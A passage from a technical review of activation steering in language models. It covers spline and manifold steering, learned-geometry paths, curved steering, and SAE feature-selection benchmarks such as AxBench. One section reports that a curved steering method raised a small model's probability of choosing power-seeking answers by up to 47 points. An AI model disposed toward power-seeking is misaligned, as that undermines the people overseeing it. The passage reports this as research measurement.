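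The circles that matter for the sum have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, whatever the length of the cycle in the question. Feucht and colleagues found directions for these circles using only addition problems, then used them to successfully steer answers about weekdays, months and hours. They had to set the radius to ten times its natural value, so an intervention can use the correct angles and still be far off the manifold.

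### A straight line across the week

If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle of radius one, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre.

Suppose, for illustration, that the later layers compute each day's logit as five times the activation's projection onto that day's direction. The factor of five is arbitrary, but it gives reasonable probabilities on the circle. At Monday's point, Monday gets a probability of 76%, and Sunday and Tuesday get 12% each. At the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday, no day stands out: Tuesday and Wednesday get 29% each, Monday and Thursday get 14% each, and the other three days share the remaining 14%. Halfway along the arc, which is at the same angle but at the full radius, Tuesday and Wednesday get 48% each.

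The straight path also spends less of its length on the days in between than the arc does. Monday is the most likely answer for the first 36% of the line and Thursday for the last 36%, which leaves 29% for Tuesday and Wednesday together. On the arc, those two days take up two thirds of the path.

In this toy model, the angle alone determines the most likely day, consistent with what Engels and colleagues saw in Mistral. A real model's output may be less predictable for off-manifold activations, such as those near the centre.

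Both paths end at the same place, however, so a straight line that goes all the way works as well as an arc if the aim is only to make the model answer "Thursday". The shape matters when someone wants to stop partway, for example to raise an age by a controlled amount, or does not know how far to go. Adding the Monday-to-Thursday vector twice puts the activation 2.9 radii from the centre, while moving twice as far along the circle leads to Sunday.

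### Steering along a fitted curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two kinds of path in Llama 3.1 8B. They used four tasks, in which the model adds to a weekday, a month, a letter of the alphabet or a person's age. Their method has four steps:

1. Record the residual stream at layer 28 and the last token of every prompt, and keep the top 64 principal components.
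2. Average the activations of all prompts that have the same correct answer, such as Wednesday.
3. Fit a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, through these averages in order. The curve is closed for weekdays and months and open for letters and ages.
4. Choose a start and an end, mark 50 points on the curve between them, and run the model with its activation moved to each point in turn.

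They averaged the resulting outputs over 16 prompts. For the straight path, they used 50 points on the line between the same two averages.

The output in each case is a probability distribution over the possible answers, with one extra category for all other tokens. To compare two distributions p and q, multiply the two probabilities of each answer, take the square root, and add up the results:

overlap = √(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂) + √(p₃q₃) + …

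The overlap is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have no answer in common. The Hellinger distance is √(1 − overlap), and the Bhattacharyya distance is −log(overlap). For example, a distribution with 80% on Tuesday and 20% on Wednesday has an overlap of 0.95 with one that is split evenly between the two days. The Hellinger distance is then 0.23 and the Bhattacharyya distance 0.05.

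Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second spline through the model's average outputs for each answer without intervention, to represent its natural behaviour. They first checked whether answers that are far apart along the activation curve are also far apart in Hellinger distance along this output curve. They then scored each steered path by its energy, the Bhattacharyya distance from the output curve summed over the 50 points. Low energy means the model's outputs along the path resemble those it produces without intervention.

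| Task | Distance correlation, along the curve | Distance correlation, straight | Energy, along the curve | Energy, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, the straight path's energy was 2.8 times as high as the spline's. Probability passed from each value to the next in order along the spline, but jumped between non-neighbouring values along the straight path, an effect Wurgaft and colleagues call teleportation. Near the straight path's midpoint, unrelated tokens sometimes became likelier than any single answer. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* gives a weekday example in which the straight path leads the model to predict tokens that are not days.

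The energy is a sum over 50 points, so the totals may make the differences at a typical point look larger than they are. For weekdays, the average distance corresponds to an overlap with natural outputs of about 99% along the curve and 98% along the line. Most points on the straight weekday path are therefore close to natural outputs, and the larger deviations are presumably concentrated in the middle. For ages, the overlap is about 90% along the curve and 76% along the line.

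In another experiment, on the larger Llama 3.1 70B, Wurgaft and colleagues grouped the weekday questions by how many days the model had to add. Each group formed its own circle, and the circles were stacked roughly like the rings of a cylinder. The model is less certain when it has to add more days. Steering around one circle moved the model's answer through the weekdays in order and kept its uncertainty at that group's level.

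### Starting from the outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, which they call pullback. They chose a path along the output curve, such as a gradual change from Thursday to Sunday, and searched for activations that would produce it. The search started from a straight line in activation space and could adjust 32 of the principal components. It did not use the activation spline, so any resemblance between the resulting path and the spline had to come from the outputs.

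The paths bent towards the spline. On a scale where 1 means a path lies exactly on the spline, they scored 0.77 for weekdays, 0.75 for months, 0.78 for letters and 0.47 for ages, while straight lines scored between 0.23 and 0.42. For every task except weekdays, however, Wurgaft and colleagues added a small penalty that kept the length of the activation close to natural values, so that the search would not drift to a shortcut through unusually large activations. Activations far from the curve can apparently produce similar outputs, so natural behaviour alone does not show that an activation is on the manifold.

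A two-dimensional version of the experiment used a concept the model could not have learned in training. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned unrelated words to the cells of a five-by-five grid and gave the model a long random walk between neighbouring cells, written as a list of words. From this list alone, the model learned which words can follow each other, and its activations formed a curved sheet that reflected the grid. Distances along the sheet correlated with distances between outputs at 0.99, compared with 0.90 for straight-line distances. Moving along one axis of the sheet changed the row and left the column almost unchanged, and moving along the other did the reverse. Moving in a straight line again caused jumps in the output. A nine-by-nine cylinder gave the same results.

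Steering should allow this kind of independent control, so that changing one property does not disturb another. But the experimenters supplied every word's grid coordinates when they fitted the sheet. They also needed the order of the answers for the other tasks, except for weekdays and months, where they could read each answer's position from the top two principal components. Anyone steering along an unfamiliar concept would first have to discover its shape.

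### What the comparison with a straight line measures

The essay *Single Token Geometry 04* criticises Wurgaft and colleagues for not defining "manifold" well enough and for not explaining why the activation curve and the output curve should match. It has no experiments and promotes its author's theory, but its complaint about the definition has some merit, because seven averages fit a heptagon as well as a circle, even after a spline is drawn through them.

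The match between the two curves is also less surprising at layer 28 than it would be in the middle of the model, because only about three layers remain before the output. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a late layer so that the model would have finished computing the answer. Work by Feucht and colleagues suggests that steering there changes the answer but not the calculation that produced it.

The orderly transitions also result partly from how the spline is constructed. The spline from Monday to Thursday passes exactly through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, where one would expect the model to answer "Tuesday" and "Wednesday". A path of straight segments from each day to the next would pass through the same averages. On a perfect weekday circle, the midpoint of each segment is 0.90 of the radius from the centre, so this path would stay close to the circle. Comparing the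 two paths would show whether smooth curvature matters, or only passing through the averages.

The straight-line condition also differs from ordinary steering, although Wurgaft and colleagues present it as the standard method of adding a vector. Let c₀ and c₁ be the average activations for the start and end values, and h the activation of a particular prompt. Adding a fraction t of the difference between the averages gives

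h + t(c₁ − c₀) = (1 − t)c₀ + t c₁ + (h − c₀)

The terms (1 − t)c₀ + t c₁ give a point on the straight line. The remaining term, h − c₀, is the difference between this prompt's activation and the average, and ordinary steering keeps it. Wurgaft and colleagues' straight-line condition replaces the entire activation with the point on the line, which discards this difference. Their spline condition replaces only the 64 principal components and keeps the rest of the prompt's activation. The two conditions therefore differ in how much of the activation they replace as well as in the shape of the path, and the 2.8-fold difference in energy may reflect both.

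### A matched comparison, and paths without labels

In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) repeated the four tasks with the straight line and the spline restricted to the same 64 components. They mainly wanted to test a method that can construct the path without labelled averages.

A Riemannian metric is a rule for measuring the length of a small step, which may depend on where the step starts and its direction. The shortest path under such a rule, called a geodesic, can be curved. Oozeer and colleagues want a step's length to reflect how much it changes the model's output. Computing this exactly means working through the model's remaining layers at every point, so they trained a small encoder network to map activations into a new space, where the ordinary distance between two activations approximates the Hellinger distance between their outputs. An optimiser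 then starts from a straight line of 50 points and shortens the path as measured in that space.

This removes the need to label each prompt or decide in advance whether the concept is a circle or a line. It still requires a list of possible answers, such as the seven weekday names, and the experiments used labelled averages as the endpoints of each path. The energies below use the same kind of distance as before but are not on the same scale as those of Wurgaft and colleagues.

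| Task | Straight line, 64 components | Spline, 64 components | Learned path, whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 |
| Months | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 |
| Letters | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| Ages | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 |

When the spline and the straight line replaced the same components, the spline had almost no advantage in energy and was slightly worse for months and ages. This suggests that much of the original gap came from the mismatch between the conditions. The evidence is weaker for weekdays and months because neither path steered the model well there. A weekday was the most likely token at only 4% to 5% of the points on the weekday paths, and only 29% of those paths ended with the target day as the most likely token. These failures are hard to reconcile with the clean weekday transitions that Wurgaft and colleagues report for what should be the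 same spline method. Letters and ages give a better comparison, and the two paths scored similarly there too.

The spline still did better on order, which energy does not measure. For months, letters and ages, it passed through more of the intermediate values than the other two methods did, reaching 95% of them on ages.

The learned path reached its target more reliably than the other two methods. For weekdays, the target was the most likely token at the end of the path for 76% of pairs. For ages, the target's probability averaged 0.79, compared with 0.14 for the other methods. The learned path's outputs were much more natural for weekdays and months, but less natural for letters and ages, which have more possible answers. On ages, it passed through only 14% of the intermediate values, so it would be a poor way to raise an age gradually.

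It is unclear whether the learned geometry explains the better results. The learned path replaced all 4,096 numbers in the activation, while the baselines replaced 64 components. When Oozeer and colleagues trained encoders on the 64 components instead, the resulting paths did no better than the straight line. They did not test a straight line through the whole activation, which they name as a next step. On weekdays, they compared the encoder's path with one found using the exact output-based metric, and the two differed by only 0.2% of the distance between their ends. But both searches started from the same straight line, so the paths would also agree this closely if neither had moved far from it.

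These results also make it unclear whether the mismatch in the earlier study helped or hurt the straight line. Replacing the whole activation may have hurt it by erasing useful information about the prompt, but may also have helped it by removing conflicting information about the original answer.

### Adding a vector to a belief about numbers

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, used ordinary steering as their baseline. They gave Llama 3.2 1B a long list of whole numbers drawn at random from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one roughly follow the same curve, with the right mean and standard deviation. This makes it easy to see side effects, such as when an intervention meant to change only the mean also changes the standard deviation.

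In one experiment, the standard deviation was kept at 100 while the mean varied from 300 to 700, and the average activations for each mean formed a curve. Adding half the difference between the average activations for 700 and 300 moved the mean from 300 to 500 as intended, but it also made the predictions much more spread out. Moving the activation along a spline through the average activations instead kept the spread close to 100.

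A blend of two bell curves shows how this can happen. If the model mixed its predictions for 300 and 700 in equal parts, each with a standard deviation of 100, the mean would be 500, but the standard deviation would be √(100² + 200²) ≈ 224. The steered model may not produce exactly this blend, but its error is of the same kind. A similar error occurs at the midpoint between Monday and Thursday, where probability spreads over several days.

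Sarfati and colleagues also steered with linear probes, classifiers that read a value from an activation. They trained a probe for each of several means, and the probe directions changed smoothly from one mean to the next. Adding a fixed direction, the difference between the probes for 700 and 300, again widened the spread. Letting the direction change with the target mean kept the spread steady, but only between about 300 and 500.

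An independent reproduction confirmed the results for both the spline and the changing probe direction. Even with the original code, it could not match the reported accuracy for estimating one probe from its neighbours. The comparison between the spline and the added vector does not depend on that figure.

This is the clearest evidence that a curved path can reduce a side effect of ordinary steering. But it concerns only one small model and lists of numbers, where the experimenters know the exact distribution the model should predict, and few things people want to steer are so well defined.

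### Free text

All the path comparisons so far measure the distribution over the next token, usually within a fixed set of answers. A steered model's answer could shift smoothly from Tuesday to Wednesday in such a test, yet the model could still write a paragraph badly. Wurgaft and colleagues list longer outputs, and concepts such as refusal and flattery, as open problems.

Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, tested longer answers. Their method needs only examples with and without a trait, not an ordered set of values. It uses kernel principal component analysis, which here finds patterns in products of an activation's coordinates as well as in the coordinates themselves. A straight step in the resulting space corresponds to a curved one in the original space. The method moves an activation in the direction from the average without the trait to the average with it,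 maps the result approximately back to the original space, and restores the part of the original activation that the mapping lost. The baseline adds a vector in the direction of the difference between the two averages in the original space.

On multiple-choice questions, the curved method did better than adding a vector in seven of eight comparisons. In Llama 3.2 1B, for example, it raised the probability of the power-seeking answer by up to 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for the added vector. In Phi-3.5-mini, it raised the probability of answers that accept human correction by 93 points, compared with 2 for the vector.

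For free text, a language model rated each response from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed a trait. The table gives the average increase over responses without steering.

| Trait | Llama, added vector | Llama, curved method | Phi, added vector | Phi, curved method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 54.9 | 28.2 | 85 | 75 |
| Rudeness | 85.7 | 26.1 | 61 | 100 |
| Excitement | 41.4 | 37.9 | 90 | 90 |
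| Sadness | 15.4 | 19.5 | 85 | 100 |

The added vector did better in four of the eight comparisons and the curved method in three, with one tie. On average, the added vector raised the trait score by 65 points and the curved method by 60. The curved method's large advantage on multiple-choice questions therefore did not carry over to writing. The trait score does not measure whether the text remained fluent or accurate, so these results do not show whether the curved method has fewer side effects.

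It is also uncertain whether these traits lie on curves. Raval and colleagues trained autoencoders on the activations and compared the shortest path between two points, measured through the decoder, with the straight distance between them in the autoencoder's compressed space. They take a ratio other than 1 as a sign of curvature, but a flat decoder that stretched every distance threefold would give a ratio of 3, and one that stretched some directions more than others would give a range of ratios. Their tests on artificial data, where they could set the curvature themselves, are more convincing. The curved method stayed closer to the data than the added vector when the curvature was high, and the two performed about equally when it was low.

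## Benchmarks of control by single features

People who steer with an SAE usually search the feature labels for the concept they want, add that one feature's decoder direction at every token, and read the model's output. This is simpler than following a curve. Golden Gate Claude worked similarly, but Anthropic had picked that example by hand. To find out how often the method works, researchers need to test it on many concepts that weren't selected for their success and compare it with other methods.

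### AxBench

The benchmark *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) takes its concepts from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts labels written by language models for the features of many SAEs. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 labelled Gemma Scope features at each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. They steered the instruction-tuned versions of these models towards each concept while the models answered ten general instructions drawn at random. For each concept, they tried 14 steering coefficients, chose the one that scored best on five of the instructions, and reported its score on the other five.

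A language model judges each response on three points: whether it contains the concept, whether it relates to the instruction, and whether it is fluent. Each gets a score of 0, 1 or 2, and the overall score is their harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Jørgensen and Hansen give examples from a later run of the test. When they steered with an alcohol feature and asked how to say "good evening" in French, the model answered "Bonsoir" and then warned against excessive drinking. The judge gave 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so the overall score, which is the harmonic mean, was 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = 1.5. With a China feature, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. It scored 2 for the concept, 0 for the instruction and 1 for fluency. The overall score was 0, because the harmonic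 mean approaches 0 as any one of the scores does. An ordinary average would have been 1.

A low average on AxBench can include some high-scoring responses. For example, SAEs averaged 0.165, which would result if about one response in nine scored 1.5 and the rest scored 0.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
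| LoReFT (fine-tuning) | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning) | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature with the concept's label | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| Linear probe | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |

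For prompting, a language model writes an instruction to include the concept in every answer. LoReFT and LoRA are fine-tuning methods that train small additions to the model on 72 responses containing the concept. Difference-in-means, a common method, computes a steering vector from 72 texts with the concept and 72 without it. Wu and colleagues designed ReFT-r1, which learns one direction from the same examples and trains it both to detect the concept and to produce it.

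Prompting had a win rate of 94.5% against the labelled SAE feature, with ties counted as half a win. Difference-in-means had a win rate of only 58.7%, and it was barely ahead at layer 31 of the larger model. Some simple methods, such as linear probes, did worse than SAEs. The gap between prompting and SAE features was wider in the larger model, because prompting's score rose from about 0.7 to 1.07 while SAE features averaged about 0.17 in both models.

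The comparison favors prompting and fine-tuning over the SAE. The models were already trained to follow prompts, and the fine-tuning methods get new examples of each concept, while a pretrained SAE needs none. The concepts also come from the SAE's feature labels, some of which may be wrong. If a feature is labeled "baseball" but responds to something else, the other methods can still produce text about baseball, so only the SAE loses points.

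Wu and colleagues partly blame the labels, which they describe as skewed towards single tokens and poor at abstractions, but one of their own results complicates this explanation. They also used labelled examples to pick, for each concept, the SAE feature whose activation best separated texts with the concept from texts without it. The average AUC for detection rose from 0.70 to 0.92, so the features chosen by label had often been poor detectors of their own concepts. Steering did not improve, with an average score of 0.157 for the new features and 0.165 for those chosen by label. Choosing features by detection is still common. For example, *MAxBench* (2026) ranks SAE features of Llama 3.1 8B by how well their activations separate texts with a concept from texts without it.

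### Input and output scores

A feature that reliably detects something in the text can still steer badly if it has little effect on what the model writes next. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) define one score for a feature's response to the text and another for its effect on the output. Both scores use the 20 tokens that the feature's decoder direction promotes most. They find these tokens with the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer directly to the decoder direction, skipping any layers in between.

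To compute the input score, Arad and colleagues take 20 to 100 sentences that activate the feature and note the token in each on which the feature is most active. The score is the share of these tokens that are also on this list.

The output score comes from an intervention. The model receives the neutral prompt "In my experience,", and the feature's activation goes up by ten times the strongest activation of any feature there. Arad and colleagues then find the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens in the model's prediction. If it has rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of V tokens, they compute

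P = (1 − r/V) p

with and without the intervention, and the output score is the difference. The rank hardly matters in practice. A token at rank r cannot have a probability above 1/r, so the rank term never lowers P by more than 1/V, and Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens. The output score is therefore almost exactly the rise in the probability of the likeliest token on the list.

A feature at layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B, whose list consists of forms of "primary", had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Moderate steering had no clear effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if "primary" had been the previous word. A feature for hair at layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. At a suitable coefficient, it turned "She saw a" into a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Few features scored high on both. Input scores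 were high in roughly the first half of the layers and output scores in the last third, and both were low in between.

Arad and colleagues then removed features with low output scores and counted how often the steered text contained tokens from each remaining feature's list. The average rose from 0.5–0.6 tokens per continuation to 1.1–1.4 at the strictest threshold. This test is partly circular, because the output score already measures how much steering promotes the same tokens. AxBench is a better check, because its judge is given only the concept's label.

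| Features kept, Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe the gain as two- to threefold and conclude that SAEs are competitive with supervised methods. They compared their filtered scores with the SAE scores published by Wu and colleagues, which were 0.191 at layer 20 and 0.140 at layer 31. Against their own unfiltered scores, the gain is 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. Most of the apparent gain at layer 31 preceded filtering, since the unfiltered score of 0.387 is already almost three times the published one.

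Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain this discrepancy. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge and matched the instructions to the concept, for example by pairing a mathematical concept with mathematical problems. The order of averaging also contributes. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of the three scores for each response and then averages over responses, while Arad and colleagues first average each score over five responses. If one response contains the concept but ignores the instruction, another does the reverse, and both are fluent, AxBench gives each an overall score of 0. Averaging first gives scores of 1, 1 and 2, whose harmonic mean is 1.2. This order can raise the result but never lower it, so the filtered SAE scores are not comparable with the published scores for LoRA or ReFT-r1.

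Filtering also reduces the set of concepts being scored, because it drops those whose features have little effect rather than finding better features for them. The supervised methods' scores still cover all 500 concepts.

*From Input to Output* (2026) takes this into account by plotting the average steering score against the share of concepts kept. It tests a new filter that uses a language model to read descriptions of what activates each feature and how the feature affects the output. On 500 concepts at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, the area under the new filter's curve was 23.2% larger than without filtering and 30.5% larger than with the output score. These figures imply that filtering by the output score gave an area about 6% smaller than no filtering. The output score may still help at strict thresholds, but it did not rank features well overall on this model.

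The useful threshold also depends on how researchers choose candidate features. A threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of the randomly chosen Gemma features. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), a study of decoder geometry, the same threshold removed none of 300 Llama features that were already candidates for steering refusal.

### Change in next-token confidence

The output score asks whether a feature promotes its own tokens. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, select features by a cruder property, which is how much amplifying them changes the model's confidence in its next token. Their measure is the average negative log-probability of the k likeliest tokens:

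Cₖ = −(1/k)(log p₁ + … + log pₖ)

They found that k = 1, which uses only the most likely token, worked best. If a feature raises the highest token probability from 0.2 to 0.8, C falls from 1.61 to 0.22, a change of −1.39. A feature that makes the model less certain gives a positive change. The change does not depend on which token is most likely or on the feature's label.

Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs with about 16,000 features each, covering three models, five SAE types and six levels of sparsity. They labelled 100 features in each SAE and used them to steer the models under the AxBench rules.

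| Features used | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The reported average improvement of 52.52% over the output score is a difference in percentage points. Selecting features by output score raised steering scores by an average of 75.11% over no selection, and selecting them by change in confidence raised the scores by 127.63%. Measured against the output score itself, the improvement is about 30%. It also varies a good deal between SAE types. The change in confidence did better in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and SAE type, but with Gated SAEs on Gemma 2 9B it scored 0.143, against 0.389 for the output score.

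Some of the gain may come from selecting features after seeing their scores. Wang and colleagues group the features by the size of the change, measure how well each group steers, and keep the best group and the better sign for each SAE. The best of several noisy scores tends to be too high. Even so, both criteria roughly doubled the average score, and all the scores came from the same judge and procedure. This is the cleanest evidence that many SAE features have almost no useful effect on text and pull the average down.

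The study's main question was whether more interpretable SAEs steer better. Wang and colleagues measured interpretability by having a language model describe a feature and then use the description to predict which new texts would activate the feature. They compared this score with the steering score using Kendall's rank correlation, which is based on how often the more interpretable SAE in a pair also steers better. Before selection, the correlation was 0.298, meaning the two rankings agreed on about 65% of pairs. After selection by change in confidence, it was 0.082, or about 54% agreement, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

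Both comparisons use an interpretability score for the whole SAE, while the second steering score covers only the selected features. The result is therefore a reason not to choose an SAE by its average interpretability. This correlation cannot show whether the individual features that steer well are hard to interpret.

### Labels from tagged posts

Jørgensen and Hansen went back to the problem of labels. In place of a language model's descriptions, they used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where the people who ask questions tag them with topics such as "baseball". Their method treats each SAE feature as a possible detector for each tag:

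1. For every post, compute the share of tokens on which the feature is active, and predict the tag if this share exceeds a threshold.
2. Compare the predictions with the real tags using the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (how many predictions are right) and recall (how many tagged posts the feature finds). A correction makes the scores comparable between common and rare tags.
3. Drop tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001.
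4. Keep the 50 best pairs of feature and tag in each forum.

They applied this to SAEs with about 131,000 features at layers 17 and 32 of Gemma 2 9B, and steered by clamping the resulting features. Layer 17 is the fairer test, because they had tuned the method only on layer 32. With tags from several of the forums, the features scored roughly 0.6 on AxBench, about the same as LoRA in the original study. That is well above the published scores for difference-in-means and for SAE features with Neuronpedia labels. A random sample of 100 features with Neuronpedia labels scored about as poorly as the published ones, so a more lenient test does not explain the improvement.

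Prompting still did better than the SAE features, mostly in fluency and in following the instruction. On the concept score alone, the SAE features did nearly as well. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels than with Neuronpedia's, probably because short topic names are easier to work into a text. LoRA might have gained from the new labels too, but its score comes from the old concepts, so the claim that SAE features match LoRA rests on an uneven comparison.

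The new labels accounted for only part of the improvement, because the selected features still steered better than randomly chosen ones when Jørgensen and Hansen restored their old Neuronpedia labels. The method evidently finds features that are good for steering in general, perhaps because it favours topics that are common in text. Removing the output score from the method made only a modest difference. The sparsity of the SAE also mattered little, whereas Wang and colleagues had found that, before feature selection, interpretability and steering were most closely related in the sparsest SAEs.

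Jørgensen and Hansen may have succeeded where the detectors in AxBench failed, although both studies used labelled data, because they didn't need a feature for every concept. Wu and colleagues had to use the best match for each of their concepts, however poor it was, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 closest matches per forum out of a very large number of possible pairs. Their results show that an SAE contains some features with accurate labels and strong effects, but it may not have one for the particular concept someone wants to steer towards.

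They also found that the judge made scoring errors. A feature for Spain made the model write a code comment in Spanish, and a feature for training made it repeat "hypertrophy", a word for muscle growth, but the judge gave both responses 0 for the concept. Such errors lower every method's scores, but they probably affect SAE features more than prompts, since a prompt usually makes the model name the concept outright.

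Choosing features from labelled data does not reliably find the best set, even when many act together. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, steered Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B with the 100 or more features whose activity differed most between two sets of texts. Adding more features from this ranking soon stopped helping. Replacing some top-ranked features with others whose decoder directions were close to those of the features they kept raised success rates in all 24 comparisons, though by at most 4.5 percentage points. They attribute this to feature splitting, which leaves fragments of one concept at very different places in the ranking.

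### A replication on Llama 3.1

Benchmark averages do not show how a particular feature fails. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) looked closely at single features in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, repeating Anthropic's demonstrations on Llama 3.1 8B with SAEs from Llama Scope. They reproduced the basic findings. A coffee feature at layer 18 responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and more strongly to sentences closer to the topic. Steering with this feature at a coefficient of 2 made the model continue "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

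Other features did not match their labels. A layer 29 feature labeled "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff". When Ronge and colleagues subtracted the feature from a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". Another feature, with a label about Morocco, also responded to "morsel" and "morals". A third, with a label about climate change, was active on almost 97% of all tokens.

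Accurate labels would not be enough to choose between similar features. Layer 18 had five features with labels about coffee. In their replication, Ronge and colleagues wrote a list of ten terms to fit each label, such as "Cold brew" for drinks and "Coffeehouse playlist" for café culture. The matching feature was the most active for only two of the five lists. Dilution should produce many overlapping features for one topic, but so should feature splitting, and Ronge and colleagues did not check whether the coffee features lie along a curve.

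The effect of the coefficient was hard to predict. When asked for a favourite drink, the model answered coffee with a feature for the health effects of coffee at a coefficient of 5, but at 6 it first named tea, and at 8 its grammar began to break down. A tennis feature changed its answer for favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a coefficient of 1, and to tennis only at 2. The change to soccer may be due to chance, since each setting had one randomly sampled continuation and even a tiny change in the probabilities can produce a different text.

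Ronge and colleagues offer these as examples and do not estimate how common such failures are. They argue that in safety-critical uses, even a few easily found failures are a concern. Some of the problems may be specific to Llama Scope, since Jørgensen and Hansen also failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with SAEs from that collection. Steering in Llama worked best in the middle layers and had little effect in late ones, whereas in Gemma the features with high output scores were concentrated in the last third of the layers. The output score measures an immediate effect on the next token, so it may be low for middle-layer features that influence a whole passage less directly.

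### SAEs with frozen random parts

A feature that steers well may not be a direction the model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how well SAEs perform when part of them stays random. They had reason to doubt SAEs because three of four types recovered only 7% to 9% of the known directions in artificial activations, despite explaining 71% of the variance. These activations were built from 3,200 directions, some much more common than others.

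The tests on real activations, mainly from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, used three restricted versions of the sparse autoencoder. The first has random decoder directions that never change, and the second has random encoder weights that never change. The third, called soft-frozen, lets the decoder directions change but keeps their cosine similarity with their random starting points at 0.8 or higher.

The RAVEL editing test changes one fact about a subject and checks that others stay the same. For instance, to move Paris to Japan, it copies the values of some features from the activation for "Tokyo" to the one for "Paris". A trained mask selects which features to copy. The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score is the average of success in changing the target fact and success in preserving the others.

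| SAE version (BatchTopK) | Editing score | Probing accuracy, one feature |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.72–0.74 | 0.70 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57–0.62 | 0.70 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The soft-frozen version scored 0.73 for editing, and up to 0.78 when more features could be active. Its features scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for those of the fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good results on such tests do not guarantee that an SAE has found meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs.

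The probing result supports the paper's argument well. A single feature with a fixed random decoder direction detected concepts as accurately as a trained one, and the paper suggests that among more than 70,000 features some will match a concept by luck. The evidence on editing is weaker than the headline comparison of 0.73 and 0.72 suggests, because it comes from the soft-frozen version, which can learn a great deal. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that point, whereas two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The fully frozen versions, which are the real test of randomness, did worse. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5 because it would preserve every other fact. The frozen decoder scored 0.07 to 0.12 above that baseline, and the trained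 SAE scored 0.22 to 0.24 above it.

RAVEL also differs from single-feature steering because its mask can select many features at once. A large enough group of random directions can add up to almost any change, but a single random direction would be nearly perpendicular to the concept. Running AxBench on an SAE with a frozen decoder would show directly how much single-feature steering depends on training the decoder.

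### How much better selection recovers

On Gemma 2 9B, the original gap between SAE features and prompting was about 0.9 points. Selection by change in confidence raised the SAE score to 0.29, which closes about a sixth of that gap if prompting does equally well on those concepts. With both selection and new labels, the best scores were about 0.6, which closes a little under half of it. These fractions are rough because the studies used different layers and concepts, and they overstate how far SAEs caught up because the new labels improved prompting too.

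Poor feature choices and bad labels explain a substantial part of the early failure, but probably less than half. They explain much more of the gap with difference-in-means, since that gap was small from the start and modest feature selection closes it.

All of these gains are averages over the features kept after selection. For someone who needs a particular concept, the share of concepts with a usable feature matters as much as how well the best features steer. Only *From Input to Output* reports scores that account for this share, and its best filter raised them by less than a quarter compared with no selection.

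The largest model in these comparisons has nine billion parameters. Larger models may be easier to steer, as the Golden Gate demonstration suggests, but they also follow prompts better. In AxBench, prompting improved by about half from the smaller Gemma model to the larger one, while SAE steering did not improve.

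## Measurements of side effects

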